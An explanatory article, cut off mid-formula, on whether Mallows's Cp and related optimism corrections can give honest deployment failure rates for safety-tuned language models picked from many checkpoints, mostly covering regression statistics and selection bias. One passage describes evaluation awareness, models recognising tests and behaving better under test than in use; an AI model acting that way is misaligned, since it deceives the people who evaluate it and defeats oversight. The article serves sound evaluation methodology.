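# Can Mallows's Cp Give an Honest Deployment Error for a Safety-Tuned Model Chosen from Many Checkpoints?

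## Checkpoints, safety tests and four reasons a reported error can be too low

Mallows's Cp, which the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1973, is a statistic for judging how well a fitted regression model will predict new data. A model's error on the data used to fit it is usually lower than its error on new data, because the fit has adapted to chance features of the sample. Cp corrects for this by adding a penalty that grows with the number of fitted coefficients. AI developers face a related problem when they estimate how often a language model will do something harmful in actual use.

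A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text using billions of numerical weights set during training. A safety-tuned model is one that its developer has trained further to refuse harmful requests and avoid other unwanted behaviour. During this training the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If the developer tries several separate runs, the final weights of each run are also checkpoints. A safety evaluation is a fixed set of prompts or scenarios with a grader, often another language model, that marks each response as acceptable or as a failure. The failure rate is the share of responses marked as failures. Suppose the developer runs the same evaluations on every checkpoint, releases the one with the lowest failure rate, and publishes that rate.

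Researchers do choose in roughly this way. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tuned three small open models by several recipes to refuse unsafe or unanswerable requests, and picked among the resulting checkpoints by measured behaviour rather than by training loss alone. It is harder for outsiders to see how large companies choose. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, the company takes snapshots at various points in training and generally reports results for the final one. That snapshot gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful single-turn requests, 1.67 points below the company's previous release, so the company cannot have decided what to ship on this number alone.

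The system card of an earlier model, Claude 4, led to an argument about this. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that a company that runs the same evaluations on many snapshots, and keeps training until most of them pass, may release a "lucky roll": a checkpoint that passes those tests but would often fail others of the same kind. One of the card's co-authors replied that this described most of their process poorly but was accurate for some behaviours the co-author thought mundane, such as refusing harmful requests. Another conceded that they had not kept training and testing completely separate, though they gave more weight to evaluations that had guided training less. The first concession matters because a failure rate on a fixed set of prompts usually measures refusal of harmful requests.

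### Which error the number stands for

Training error is the error on the data used to fit the model. Held-out error is the error on data not used to fit the model, even if the developer used that data to choose the model. Deployment error is the released model's failure rate on the requests it receives in use, and nobody can observe it directly before release.

Even deployment error is meaningful only with a description of the product. The 94.67% above applies to the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before the user's text. With the claude.ai system prompt, Anthropic measured 99.53%. The same weights therefore failed 5.33% of the time without the prompt and 0.47% with it.

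The expected amount by which an estimate falls below the error it is meant to estimate is its optimism:

optimism = E[target error] − E[estimate]

where E stands for the average over repetitions of the whole procedure. The statistician Bradley Efron coined the term, according to the University of Michigan's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*, a set of course notes in which the estimate is the training error and the target is the error on new responses at the same inputs.

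Suppose an agronomist fits a curve to crop yields at various doses of fertiliser. Fixed-input error is the error in predicting next year's yields at those same doses, while new-input error is the error at doses freshly drawn from the range farmers use. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, argue that new-input error is the more realistic target for most prediction problems. They also proved that for least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model, new-input error is on average never smaller than fixed-input error. An estimate can therefore be exactly right for fixed inputs and still too low for new ones. Chatbot users mostly type prompts that were not in the training data, so new-input error is closer to deployment error, as long as the new inputs resemble what those users type.

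An estimate is honest, regardless of anyone's intentions, if it meets one of two conditions. It may be unbiased for a target the developer has named, meaning it is right on average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of checkpoint. Or it may be an upper bound that holds with at least its stated probability. For example, a developer who reports "at most 3%, with 95% confidence" must use a method that gives a true statement in at least 95% of repetitions. An honest bound can still be useless, since "at most 100%" is always true.

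### Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its error

The developer uses the same scores to pick a checkpoint and to tell the public how often it fails. Scores can be suitable for one of these uses but not the other. If a grader adds one percentage point to every checkpoint's failure rate, the ranking doesn't change, but every published figure is wrong.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied public leaderboards, where each model's score is unbiased by itself but ranking the models by score introduces bias. The top model ranks first partly because of its ability and partly because the test happened to suit it, so its expected score exceeds its true mean. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks with 173 entries at the time, they estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 of the 79.2 percentage points scored by each of the two tied leaders.

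Lecture notes from Georgia Tech make the same point with only two candidates. If both have the same true error, and their independent estimates are each as likely to land above it as below, the smaller estimate is too low 75% of the time, because it is too high only when both are. According to the notes, once an error estimate affects which model the developer picks, the data behind it become a validation set instead of a test set, and the winner's error estimate has an optimistic bias.

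*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of which candidate looked best on this sample from the question of what performance to expect on fresh data if the same tuning rule were run again and its result deployed. The paper covers searches over prompts and programs built around a fixed model, but both questions also apply to a search over checkpoints. Such a search also raises a third question, about the particular checkpoint that was released. A user of the released model will care about that checkpoint, while someone judging the developer's methods may care more about the average over repetitions. The definition of honesty therefore requires a named target.

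One way to avoid this bias is to choose the checkpoint on one set of data and measure its error on another. The training runs for *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint at every optimizer step. The researchers kept the one with the highest accuracy on a separate selection set and took their published results from other benchmarks. A developer with only one set of prompts can split it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports such a check with eight checkpoints per setting and 100 prompts. In each of 200 random splits, the researchers chose a checkpoint on one half of the prompts and scored it on the other. The held-out scores matched the reported ones in every setting, so the bias from choosing a checkpoint can be negligible, at least when there are only eight to choose from.

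### Four parts of the gap

Fitting optimism is the amount by which training error understates error on new examples. It arises because the developer measures error on the same examples used to fit the weights. In the extreme case, the model has memorised the right refusals. Mallows built Cp to correct this part of the gap between reported and deployment error. Testing on held-out prompts also removes it, unless the training data contains copies or close paraphrases of those prompts.

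Selection optimism arises because the developer chose the reported model for its low score on the same data. Holding that data out of the fitting does not prevent it. The lowest observed failure rate is at most the observed rate of the truly best checkpoint, which on average equals that checkpoint's true rate. That true rate is in turn no higher than the true rate of the checkpoint the developer picked. On average, then, the chosen checkpoint's observed rate is no higher than its true rate, and it is lower whenever chance affects the choice. The size of the gap depends on how much the checkpoints' true rates differ. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) plots the range of harmfulness scores across five similarly fine-tuned models. Such a range can reflect both real differences and test noise, and a developer who sees one score per model cannot tell how much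 comes from each.

Test prompts also differ from real requests, which can make the reported error too high or too low. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it deliberately made safety prompts difficult by building them around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". Such a test probably overstates how often the model fails in ordinary use, but a test that leaves out whole kinds of request can understate it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) count narrow coverage and unrepresentative prompts among the main weaknesses of pre-release evaluations.

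The remaining part is flaws in the measurement, and the grader is the most obvious place to look for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes the situation with three quantities: the true failure rate θ, the share of failures that the grader catches, and the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The rate that comes out is

graded rate = (share caught) × θ + (share wrongly flagged) × (1 − θ)

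If θ = 2%, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses gives 2.78%, while one that catches 70% and flags nothing wrongly gives 1.4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also traces bias in both directions to missed failures and false flags. Developers sometimes accept false flags on purpose. Anthropic calls its grading of single-turn harmful requests deliberately conservative, and many of the responses it flagged for procedural detail about drugs actively discouraged drug use.

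Graders can also differ in what they measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares a grader that scores harmful content with one that scores whether the model complied with the request. For a small Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth pass through the training data, while compliance rose overall. A developer would therefore tend to choose a later checkpoint when using the harmfulness grader and an earlier one when using the compliance grader.

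A reported error can also be too low because of evaluation awareness, which *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse if it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Either possibility undermines what *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls the silent assumption of safety benchmarks, that behaviour under test is a reliable proxy for behaviour in use. The problem may also vary between checkpoints. *EvalDetectBench* cites the developer's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 verbalised such awareness rose from 20% to 80% over training. If aware checkpoints behave better under test, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest failure rate will tend to pick an aware one. Choosing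 this way also favours checkpoints whose failures the grader happens to miss.

For a held-out test the parts add up exactly. Write R for the reported failure rate of the chosen checkpoint and S for the rate it would get from the same grader on an endless supply of fresh test prompts. Let T be its rate of real failures on those prompts when it behaves as it would in use, and D its deployment error. Then

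D − R = (S − R) + (T − S) + (D − T)

The average of S − R is the selection optimism, T − S comes from the measurement, and D − T comes from the difference between test prompts and real requests. If R is a training error, S − R also includes the fitting optimism. S − R is the only one of the three terms whose sign a developer can predict without further information.

### Fifty checkpoints with the same failure rate

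Suppose a developer has 50 checkpoints and 1,000 test prompts, and every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 2%. To exclude the other parts of the gap, assume also that no test prompt appeared in the training data, the prompts are a random sample of real requests, the grader makes no mistakes, and the models behave the same under test as in use.

Each checkpoint will then fail on 20 prompts on average, though the actual counts will vary, with perhaps 17 for one checkpoint and 24 for another. The developer, who does not know about the 2%, releases the checkpoint with the smallest count and publishes that count divided by 1,000. Choosing this way does no harm, because deployment error is 2% for every checkpoint. But the published figure is too low on average because it is the lowest of fifty noisy numbers, and all of this expected shortfall is selection optimism.

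The expected shortfall depends on how many failures the checkpoints share, which is still unknown, as well as on the numbers 50, 1,000 and 2%. Neighbouring checkpoints from a single run have similar weights and will probably fail on many of the same prompts. If all fifty failed on exactly the same prompts, their counts would be identical and choosing among them would introduce no bias.

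## How Mallows's Cp corrects the training error of a linear fit

Mallows designed Cp for fitting optimism, so its derivation needs no checkpoints, only one data set and one fit. Suppose the agronomist from the fertiliser example has n plots, each with its own dose. The yield of plot i is

yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

where μᵢ is the average yield at that dose and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ², caused by differences in soil and errors in weighing. The agronomist fits a curve, and mᵢ is its height at plot i's dose. In these symbols, training error is the average of (yᵢ − mᵢ)² over the plots, and fixed-input error is the expected average of (yᵢ* − mᵢ)², where yᵢ* = μᵢ + εᵢ* is next year's yield, with fresh noise.

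### Efron's optimism theorem

Next year's miss at plot i is εᵢ* + (μᵢ − mᵢ). Squaring it produces two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages zero because the fresh noise has no connection with a curve fitted this year, which leaves

E[(yᵢ* − mᵢ)²] = σ² + E[(mᵢ − μᵢ)²]

The same expansion for this year's yield has a cross term that does not vanish, because the noise εᵢ helped to shape the curve:

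E[(yᵢ − mᵢ)²] = σ² + E[(mᵢ − μᵢ)²] − 2 Cov(yᵢ, mᵢ)

The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly two quantities move together. Here it measures how far an unusually high yield pulls its own fitted value up. Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over the plots gives

optimism = (2/n) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, mᵢ) = 2σ² × df / n

where df, the degrees of freedom, is the sum of the covariances divided by σ².

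This is Efron's optimism theorem. It holds for any inputs, any mean-zero noise and any prediction rule, as notes from the University of Michigan point out. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) also states it without any assumptions about how the fit is made. So it applies to a neural network, and to a procedure that tries many curves and keeps one, as long as the covariances include the effect of the search. But the covariances are hard to obtain because they are averages over repetitions of an experiment that the agronomist ran once.

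A prediction that ignores the data has zero degrees of freedom, and its training error needs no correction. At the other extreme, a curve that passes through every observed yield has mᵢ = yᵢ, so each covariance is σ² and the degrees of freedom are n. Its training error is zero, but its fixed-input error is 2σ², half from this year's noise, which the curve has copied, and half from next year's. Patil and colleagues interpret the degrees of freedom of any rule, including those between these extremes, as the number of independent predictors that would give a least squares fit the same optimism.

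Optimism is usually positive, but not always. In *Comment* (2004), a reply to a paper by Efron, the statistician Chunming Zhang showed that the sign depends on how a fitted value changes with its own response. If raising a response always lowers its fitted value, the covariance between them is negative and training error tends to be too high.

### Why a linear fit makes the penalty computable

A linear smoother computes its fitted values by multiplying the observed responses by a fixed matrix H:

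mᵢ = Hᵢ₁y₁ + Hᵢ₂y₂ + … + Hᵢₙyₙ

If the noise terms are uncorrelated, yᵢ has no covariance with any response except itself. Its covariance with mᵢ is then σ²Hᵢᵢ. Adding these up and dividing by σ² gives

df = H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + Hₙₙ = trace(H)

The trace of H is the sum of its diagonal entries. It does not depend on the true means μᵢ, so the agronomist can compute the degrees of freedom from H before harvesting anything.

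If we predict the overall average for every plot, each response has a weight of 1/n in its own fitted value, so the trace is 1. If we predict the average of the K plots with the nearest doses, including the plot itself, the trace is n/K. For least squares with p coefficients and no redundant predictors, H projects the responses onto the predictors, and its trace is p. Counting coefficients is therefore correct for least squares, but only because the trace equals that count.

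### Cp in two forms

Putting the trace into Efron's theorem gives Cp as an estimate of error:

estimated fixed-input error = training error + 2σ²p/n

Efron uses this form in his survey *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021). The original looks different. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, worked with the residual sum of squares, RSS, which is n times the training error, and divided it by an estimate σ̂² of the noise variance:

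Cp = RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p

If Cp and the estimated fixed-input error use the same variance σ², then Cp equals n times that error divided by σ², minus n. Subtracting n removes the noise in the new responses, which no model can predict. The result estimates how far the fitted values are from the true means, in units of σ². Here p is the number of coefficients, including the constant term if there is one. Mallows chose the letter C in honour of the statistician Cuthbert Daniel, with whom he discussed the idea around Christmas 1963.

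Mallows fitted models to many subsets of the candidate predictors and plotted Cp against p. If a subset contains every predictor that matters, its Cp should be close to p. A value well above p suggests that the subset omits an important predictor. *Scalable branch-and-bound model selection with non-monotonic criteria* (2025) still uses the scaled form and estimates the noise variance from the model with all the candidate predictors. The paper notes that when this variance is known, Cp selects the same linear model as Akaike's information criterion (AIC), another common criterion that penalizes the number of parameters.

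Suppose a least-squares fit uses n = 100 observations with noise variance σ² = 1 and p = 10 predictors with no constant term, and the true means are a linear function of those predictors. The fit matches a tenth of the noise variance, so the expected training error is 0.9. Adding the penalty, 2σ²p/n = 0.2, gives the expected fixed-input error of 1.1. In the scaled form, Cp = RSS/σ² − n + 2p, where RSS is the residual sum of squares, the expected value is 90 − 100 + 20 = 10, which equals p.

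The penalty would still be right if the linear model were wrong, because Cp needs only a correct description of the noise and of how the fit responds to it. If leaving out a curved effect adds 0.3 to the average squared error, training error and fixed-input error both rise by 0.3, to 1.2 and 1.4, and the difference is still 0.2.

However, the corrected estimate is right only on average. If the noise in the original example is Gaussian (follows the bell curve), the training error varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of about 0.13, and adding a constant 0.2 doesn't reduce this variation. A single estimate could easily be 1.0 or 1.2 when the expected error is 1.1.

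### Ridge regression and fractional degrees of freedom

Ridge regression adds to the sum of squared errors a penalty of γ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. If γ is fixed in advance, the fitted values are still a fixed matrix times the responses, so the trace formula applies. It gives

df = Σ eⱼ / (eⱼ + γ)

where e₁ to eₚ are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, the matrix of sums of squares and products of the predictors. Each eigenvalue measures how much the predictors vary in one of p independent directions. Directions with little variation lose most of their weight, while directions with a lot of variation keep nearly all of it.

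Suppose five of the ten eigenvalues are 100, five are 10, and γ = 10. The large ones contribute 100/110 each and the small ones 10/20 each, for a total of about 7.05 degrees of freedom. The penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.14, although the model still has ten coefficients, because degrees of freedom depend on how the model is fitted and not only on the number of predictors.

In 1973, Mallows extended Cp to all linear estimates under the name C_L and tried it on a ten-variable data set that Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard had used to promote ridge regression. They had recommended a shrinkage constant between 0.2 and 0.3, but Mallows's plot suggested a value nearer 0.02.

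### Stein's formula for smooth nonlinear fits

Many useful fits are not linear in the responses, so they have no fixed matrix whose trace the statistician can take. Charles Stein found a substitute. If the noise is Gaussian and each fitted value varies smoothly with the responses, then

df = E[Σ ∂mᵢ/∂yᵢ]

The derivative ∂mᵢ/∂yᵢ is the rate at which a fitted value changes with its own response when the other responses stay fixed. The formula follows from integration by parts, which gives E[Z g(Z)] = E[g′(Z)] for a standard Gaussian variable Z and a smooth function g. This identity turns a covariance into an average slope. The covariance depends on the unknown means, but a statistician can compute the slopes from the data. Their sum is an unbiased estimate of the degrees of freedom, and adding 2σ²/n times that sum to the training error gives an unbiased estimate of fixed-input error, known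 as SURE (Stein's unbiased risk estimate). For a linear smoother, the slopes are the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ, and SURE reduces to Cp.

Patil and colleagues list methods for which statisticians have worked out the sum in closed form, including the lasso (a regression method that sets some coefficients exactly to zero) and several ways of removing noise from signals. The condition is weak differentiability, which allows kinks but not jumps.

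A jump in the prediction can make the formula badly wrong. One example is a single response with mean 0 and Gaussian noise of variance 1, and a rule that predicts the response itself if it is more than √2 away from zero and 0 otherwise. The slope is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its average is the probability of the first case, 0.157. Calculating the covariance directly gives 0.572. The average slope leaves out the jump from 0 to 1.41 at the threshold, which accounts for most of the optimism. Any procedure that uses a threshold to keep or discard parts of a model has such jumps.

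### Yes-or-no outcomes

A failure rate counts mistakes, whereas Cp averages squared distances. Efron closed much of this gap in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (1986). Let yᵢ be 1 with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise, and let the prediction mᵢ also be 0 or 1. Then (yᵢ − mᵢ)² is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction, so the mean squared error is the misclassification rate. The earlier derivation goes through unchanged:

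optimism = (2/n) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, mᵢ)

For such outcomes each covariance has a simple form:

Cov(yᵢ, mᵢ) = πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) × [P(mᵢ = 1 if yᵢ = 1) − P(mᵢ = 1 if yᵢ = 0)]

The first factor is the noise variance of that outcome, and the bracket is the outcome's influence on its own prediction. The noise variance now differs from case to case, and predictions that switch between 0 and 1 are not linear in the outcomes, so the trace formula no longer gives the penalty and the statistician has to estimate it.

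One way to estimate the optimism is a parametric bootstrap. The statistician fits the model, generates many artificial sets of outcomes from the fitted probabilities, refits the model to each set, and calculates how strongly the outcomes vary with their own predictions. Efron also derived a direct approximation for logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, and applied it to 100 field-goal attempts by a professional American football player. A model with two coefficients, predicting success from distance, got 31 of the 100 kicks wrong. The estimated optimism was 0.012, which raises the error rate from 0.310 to 0.322. When Efron refitted the model to 20 of the kicks, it got 8 wrong and the estimated optimism was 0.066. The bootstrap gave similar estimates of 0.012 and 0.059.

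Efron then tested the correction on artificial data, where the true error rate is known. In 100 trials with 20 observations each, the true error averaged 0.342 and the training error 0.254. Training error was below the true error in 80% of trials, and the corrected estimate was below it in 54%. The correction did much less well within individual trials. Estimated optimism, the amount by which training error is expected to fall below true error, had a correlation of −0.84 with the actual optimism, so the correction tended to be smallest where training error was furthest below the true error. The method estimates the average optimism of a fitting procedure, not the optimism of the particular model that procedure produced.

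In 2004 Efron extended the theorem to a wide class of error measures, including deviance, which penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. For a logistic regression judged by deviance, the total covariance approaches the number of coefficients in large samples, which leads to AIC. The approximation can be poor even for ordinary data. In *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error*, Efron simulated anaemia outcomes for 200 transplant patients and fitted a logistic regression with 17 coefficients, and the estimated degrees of freedom averaged 23. Efron also warns that the corrected error can still be too low if the model that generates the artificial outcomes is wrong.

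For a safety-tuned model, yᵢ could be a label for whether the model should refuse prompt i, and mᵢ could record whether it does. The failure rate on the training prompts is then a misclassification rate of the kind Efron studied. But if every prompt has one undisputed label, πᵢ is always 0 or 1 and every covariance is zero. The penalty is therefore zero even for a model that has memorised its training prompts, because relabelling the prompts would give the same labels. Any remaining fitting optimism comes entirely from new prompts, which fixed-input error leaves out.

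### The assumptions behind Cp

Efron's theorem needs very few assumptions, but the usable form of Cp also needs fixed inputs, a known noise variance, uncorrelated errors of equal variance, and a fitting rule set in advance. All four are doubtful for a fine-tuned neural network. Cp does not need Gaussian noise or a correct linear model.

Mallows stated explicitly that the inputs are "fixed design variables" and not a random sample from some population. If the target is new-input error, the penalty is too small. Rosset and Tibshirani worked out by how much for least squares with Gaussian inputs and noise and a correct linear model: the factor 2 in the penalty becomes 2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1). With n = 100 and σ² = 1, the expected values are:

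| Coefficients | Training error | Cp penalty | Fixed-input error | New-input error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 5.21 |

The difference between error at fixed inputs and error on new inputs hardly matters with ten coefficients, but it is large with eighty. Cp still gives exactly the right fixed-input error in that case, which is about a third of the error on new inputs.

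The penalty is proportional to the noise variance σ², which statisticians usually estimate from the residuals of the largest model under consideration, dividing their sum of squares by the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. If that model leaves out something important, its residuals contain more than noise and the penalty is too large. If it has as many coefficients as observations, it leaves no residuals from which to estimate σ². *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* (2019) notes that choosing the model from which to estimate σ² can be as hard as the original model choice. Even when the estimate is good, dividing by it pushes the average of Cp slightly above p for an adequate subset. The statistician Steven Gilmour proposed an adjusted Cp that removes this excess.

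Correlated errors can make the Cp penalty much too small. Suppose the agronomist predicts every yield by the overall average of 100 plots, a fit with a trace of 1. If a wet summer raises all the yields together, so that any two errors have a correlation of 0.1, the covariances add up to 10.9σ² instead of σ². The true optimism is then almost eleven times the Cp penalty. Efron's theorem still holds, because it never required independent errors, and Efron noted the same for correlated yes-or-no outcomes. The error comes from replacing the sum of the covariances with σ² times the trace. Zhang therefore cautioned that penalties based on total degrees of freedom may need re-examination when the data are correlated. Unequal variances also break this shortcut, because a noisy observation with a large influence on its own fitted value adds more to the sum than the shortcut assumes.

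Finally, the matrix H must not depend on the responses. If an agronomist uses the yields to pick the three most promising of ten predictors and then reports p = 3, the procedure has more than three degrees of freedom. *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al* (2004) objects to a common use of Cp on this ground, noting that Mallows introduced it as an unbiased error estimate for least squares, not for a model selected using the data.

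### Mallows's warnings about the minimum

Mallows's 1973 paper presents the Cp plot as a way to see the structure of the data and notice ambiguities, and it finds no support for treating the subset with the smallest Cp as the "best" one. Part of the reason is noise. Adding one useless predictor to an adequate model changes Cp by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Mallows hoped this would make people hesitate to read meaning into differences of a few units or less. In the ten-variable data set from the ridge example, 39 of the 58 subsets with published Cp values passed an adequacy test that Mallows derived.

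Mallows also calculated exactly how well the minimum-Cp rule predicts when the predictors are uncorrelated and the sample is large. Adding a predictor changes Cp by 2 − t², where t is its estimated coefficient divided by the standard error. The rule therefore keeps every predictor with t² above 2, and a useless predictor passes that threshold 15.73% of the time. The rule predicts better than keeping every predictor when the true coefficients are smaller than 0.78 standard errors. It does worst at 1.88 standard errors, where an effect is large enough to matter but noise often makes the rule drop it. If all the coefficients have that size, the expected squared distance between the fitted values and the true means is 165% of what full least squares would give. Selecting at the stricter, conventional 5% level can raise that figure to 246%. Mallows concluded that the rule "cannot be recommended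 universally".

The trouble comes more from keeping or dropping each coefficient entirely than from minimising the criterion. Ridge regression instead shrinks the coefficients by an amount that changes gradually with the data. When Mallows used C_L to choose that amount, again with uncorrelated predictors, the result beat full least squares for every possible set of true coefficients, provided there were at least four coefficients.

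*More Comments on Cp* (Mallows, 1995) studies regressions with many variables and many weak effects. It shows that a pattern often seen in Cp plots can arise in a simple way under those conditions, and gives a formula for estimating the risk of the minimum-Cp rule. *AIC, Cp and estimators of loss for elliptically symmetric distributions* (2013) describes minimising Cp as the rule used in practice, but cites Mallows's advice to look at the shape of the plot instead, especially when some predictors are highly correlated. As a compromise, Gilmour suggested finding the model with the smallest Cp, then testing whether it is really better than a simpler one.

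According to Mallows, the rule performs badly exactly when many subsets are close competitors, and no selection rule can be reliable with such data. A developer whose checkpoints have similar failure rates is in much the same position. Mallows's calculations concern how well the chosen model predicts, but the smallest Cp value also underestimates that model's error on average.

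## Why the smallest Cp value is itself too low

Cp can be right on average for every candidate model and still be too low for the model with the smallest value. Suppose the agronomist lists some candidate models before the harvest, fits them all to the same yields, and computes the Cp estimate of error for each. As with the lowest failure rate among checkpoints, the smallest estimate is on average no higher than the error of the best candidate, the one with the lowest expected error:

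E[smallest estimate] ≤ error of the best candidate

Noise usually leads the agronomist to some other candidate, whose error is higher, so the reported figure falls short for two reasons. Tibshirani and Rosset (2019), in *Excess Optimism*, named the total shortfall and gave it a counterpart in degrees of freedom:

excess optimism = error of the chosen model − E[smallest estimate]

excess degrees of freedom = df of the whole procedure − E[df counted for the chosen model]

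The Cp penalty uses the degrees of freedom counted for the chosen model, which leave out the search over models. The covariance definition, applied to the whole procedure, includes the search. The excess degrees of freedom are the average difference between the two. By Efron's optimism theorem, the smallest Cp value underestimates prediction error by an average of 2σ² times this excess, an amount called the excess optimism. Errors here are totals over the n observations, so dividing by n gives the error per observation.

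### Fifty predictors of pure noise

Suppose we have 100 observations and 50 orthogonal predictors that have no effect on the response, and we search all of the roughly 10¹⁵ subsets of predictors. Because the predictors are orthogonal, each estimated coefficient stays the same whichever other predictors are in the model. Dividing each estimate by its standard error then gives 50 independent standard normal z-scores.

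Mallows showed that the subset with the smallest Cp then contains exactly the predictors with z² above 2. A useless predictor exceeds this threshold with probability 0.1573, so the selected subset has 7.9 predictors on average, and the Cp penalty includes 7.9 degrees of freedom for them.

The covariance definition gives a much larger number. A predictor contributes z² to the covariance sum if the rule keeps it and nothing if the rule drops it. Over all useless predictors z² averages 1, but over those that pass the threshold it averages 3.64. The procedure therefore has 50 × 0.1573 × 3.64 = 28.6 degrees of freedom. The excess is 20.8, and the smallest Cp estimate is too low by 41.5σ² in total. (Per predictor, these are the same 0.157 and 0.572 as in the threshold rule for which Stein's formula fails.)

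With σ² = 1, the expected values per observation are:

| Model | df counted | Actual df | Training error | Cp estimate | Fixed-input error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictors | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 50 predictors | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Smallest Cp | 7.9 | 28.6 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.29 |

Cp is exactly right for the two models fixed in advance. For the winner it gives 0.87, which is less than the noise variance, and no model can predict new responses that well. The winner is worse than a model with no predictors. How much this matters depends on the sample size. With 10,000 observations instead of 100, the same total of 41.5σ² would be only 0.004σ² per observation.

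### Breiman's warning

Leo Breiman had already made this calculation in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression* (Breiman, 1992), for the total squared distance between the fitted values and the true means. With p orthogonal noise predictors, the estimate of this distance from the smallest Cp averages −0.26pσ², although a squared distance cannot be negative. Breiman gave the actual value as 0.58pσ². The difference is 0.84pσ², or 42σ² for 50 predictors, which agrees with the 41.5σ² above apart from rounding. Breiman called quoting such figures after a search for the best subset a "quiet scandal" among statisticians.

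Breiman also simulated regressions with 40 correlated predictors, deleting them one at a time and then choosing among the resulting models. With 600 observations, noise variance 1 and 500 repetitions, the average squared distances were:

| True coefficients | According to the smallest Cp | Actual, same model | Best model in each repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | −9.3 | 22.6 | 0.0 |
| 3 strong | −5.8 | 24.1 | 3.1 |
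| 21 weak | 6.6 | 35.1 | 29.9 |

The shortfall is between 28 and 32 in every row. The formula for orthogonal noise predictors gives −10.3 and 22.9 for the first row, so it works well here even though the predictors are correlated. Breiman was surprised that 600 observations did not remove the bias, but the formula explains this because the total excess depends on the number of predictors and not on the sample size. When Breiman chose the model on a second data set instead, the shortfall in the last row fell to about 5.

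These results apply to fixed inputs. In a companion study of new inputs, Breiman and Spector (1992) also found that Cp was highly biased when used to choose among submodels. Cross-validation and the bootstrap gave the best results.

### Why the number of candidates is a poor guide

Now suppose the agronomist fixes the order of the 50 noise predictors in advance and considers only nested models, which are the model with no predictors, the model with the first, the model with the first two, and so on. Each added predictor changes Cp by 2 − z², where z is its z-score. This is an average rise of 1, so Cp tends to increase as the models get longer. For a model with d predictors to have a lower Cp than the empty model, its d squared z-scores must add up to more than 2d. The probability of this is 15.7% for one predictor, 2.9% for ten and about 0.004% for fifty. Adding longer models therefore hardly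 changes the minimum.

Tibshirani and Rosset proved that without any signal (that is, when all the true means are zero), the excess for nested least-squares models is below 10 degrees of freedom however many models compete. The excess optimism is then below 20σ². When the models add one predictor at a time, the excess can be calculated exactly:

excess df = Σ d^(d/2) e^(−d) / Γ(d/2 + 1), summed over d = 1, …, p

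where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A single predictor gives 0.415, and the sum levels off at about 1.63. With 50 nested noise predictors, Cp counts 0.9 degrees of freedom on average while the procedure uses 2.6, and the reported error is too low by 3.3σ² in total. That is less than a tenth of the shortfall when the search covers all subsets.

The excess can be small even with infinitely many candidates. Tibshirani and Rosset considered multiplying every coefficient of a full least-squares fit by the same factor between 0 and 1, chosen by minimising SURE, the generalisation of Cp. The excess is then at most 2 degrees of freedom for any number of coefficients, because the chosen factor changes gradually with the data. They could not prove a similar bound for ridge regression with correlated predictors, where the SURE curve can have several dips and a small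 change in the data can move the minimum from one dip to another.

### The price of a search when some effects are real

In *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, Tibshirani (2014) introduced the term "search degrees of freedom" for the part of a procedure's flexibility that comes from selecting variables. It is the degrees of freedom of a least-squares refit on the selected variables, computed from the covariance definition, minus the average number of variables selected. For the subset with the smallest Cp, this equals the excess degrees of freedom.

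Tibshirani derived an exact formula for orthogonal predictors. If a rule keeps every predictor whose estimated coefficient is more than t standard errors from zero, then

search df = t × Σ [φ(t − uⱼ) + φ(t + uⱼ)]

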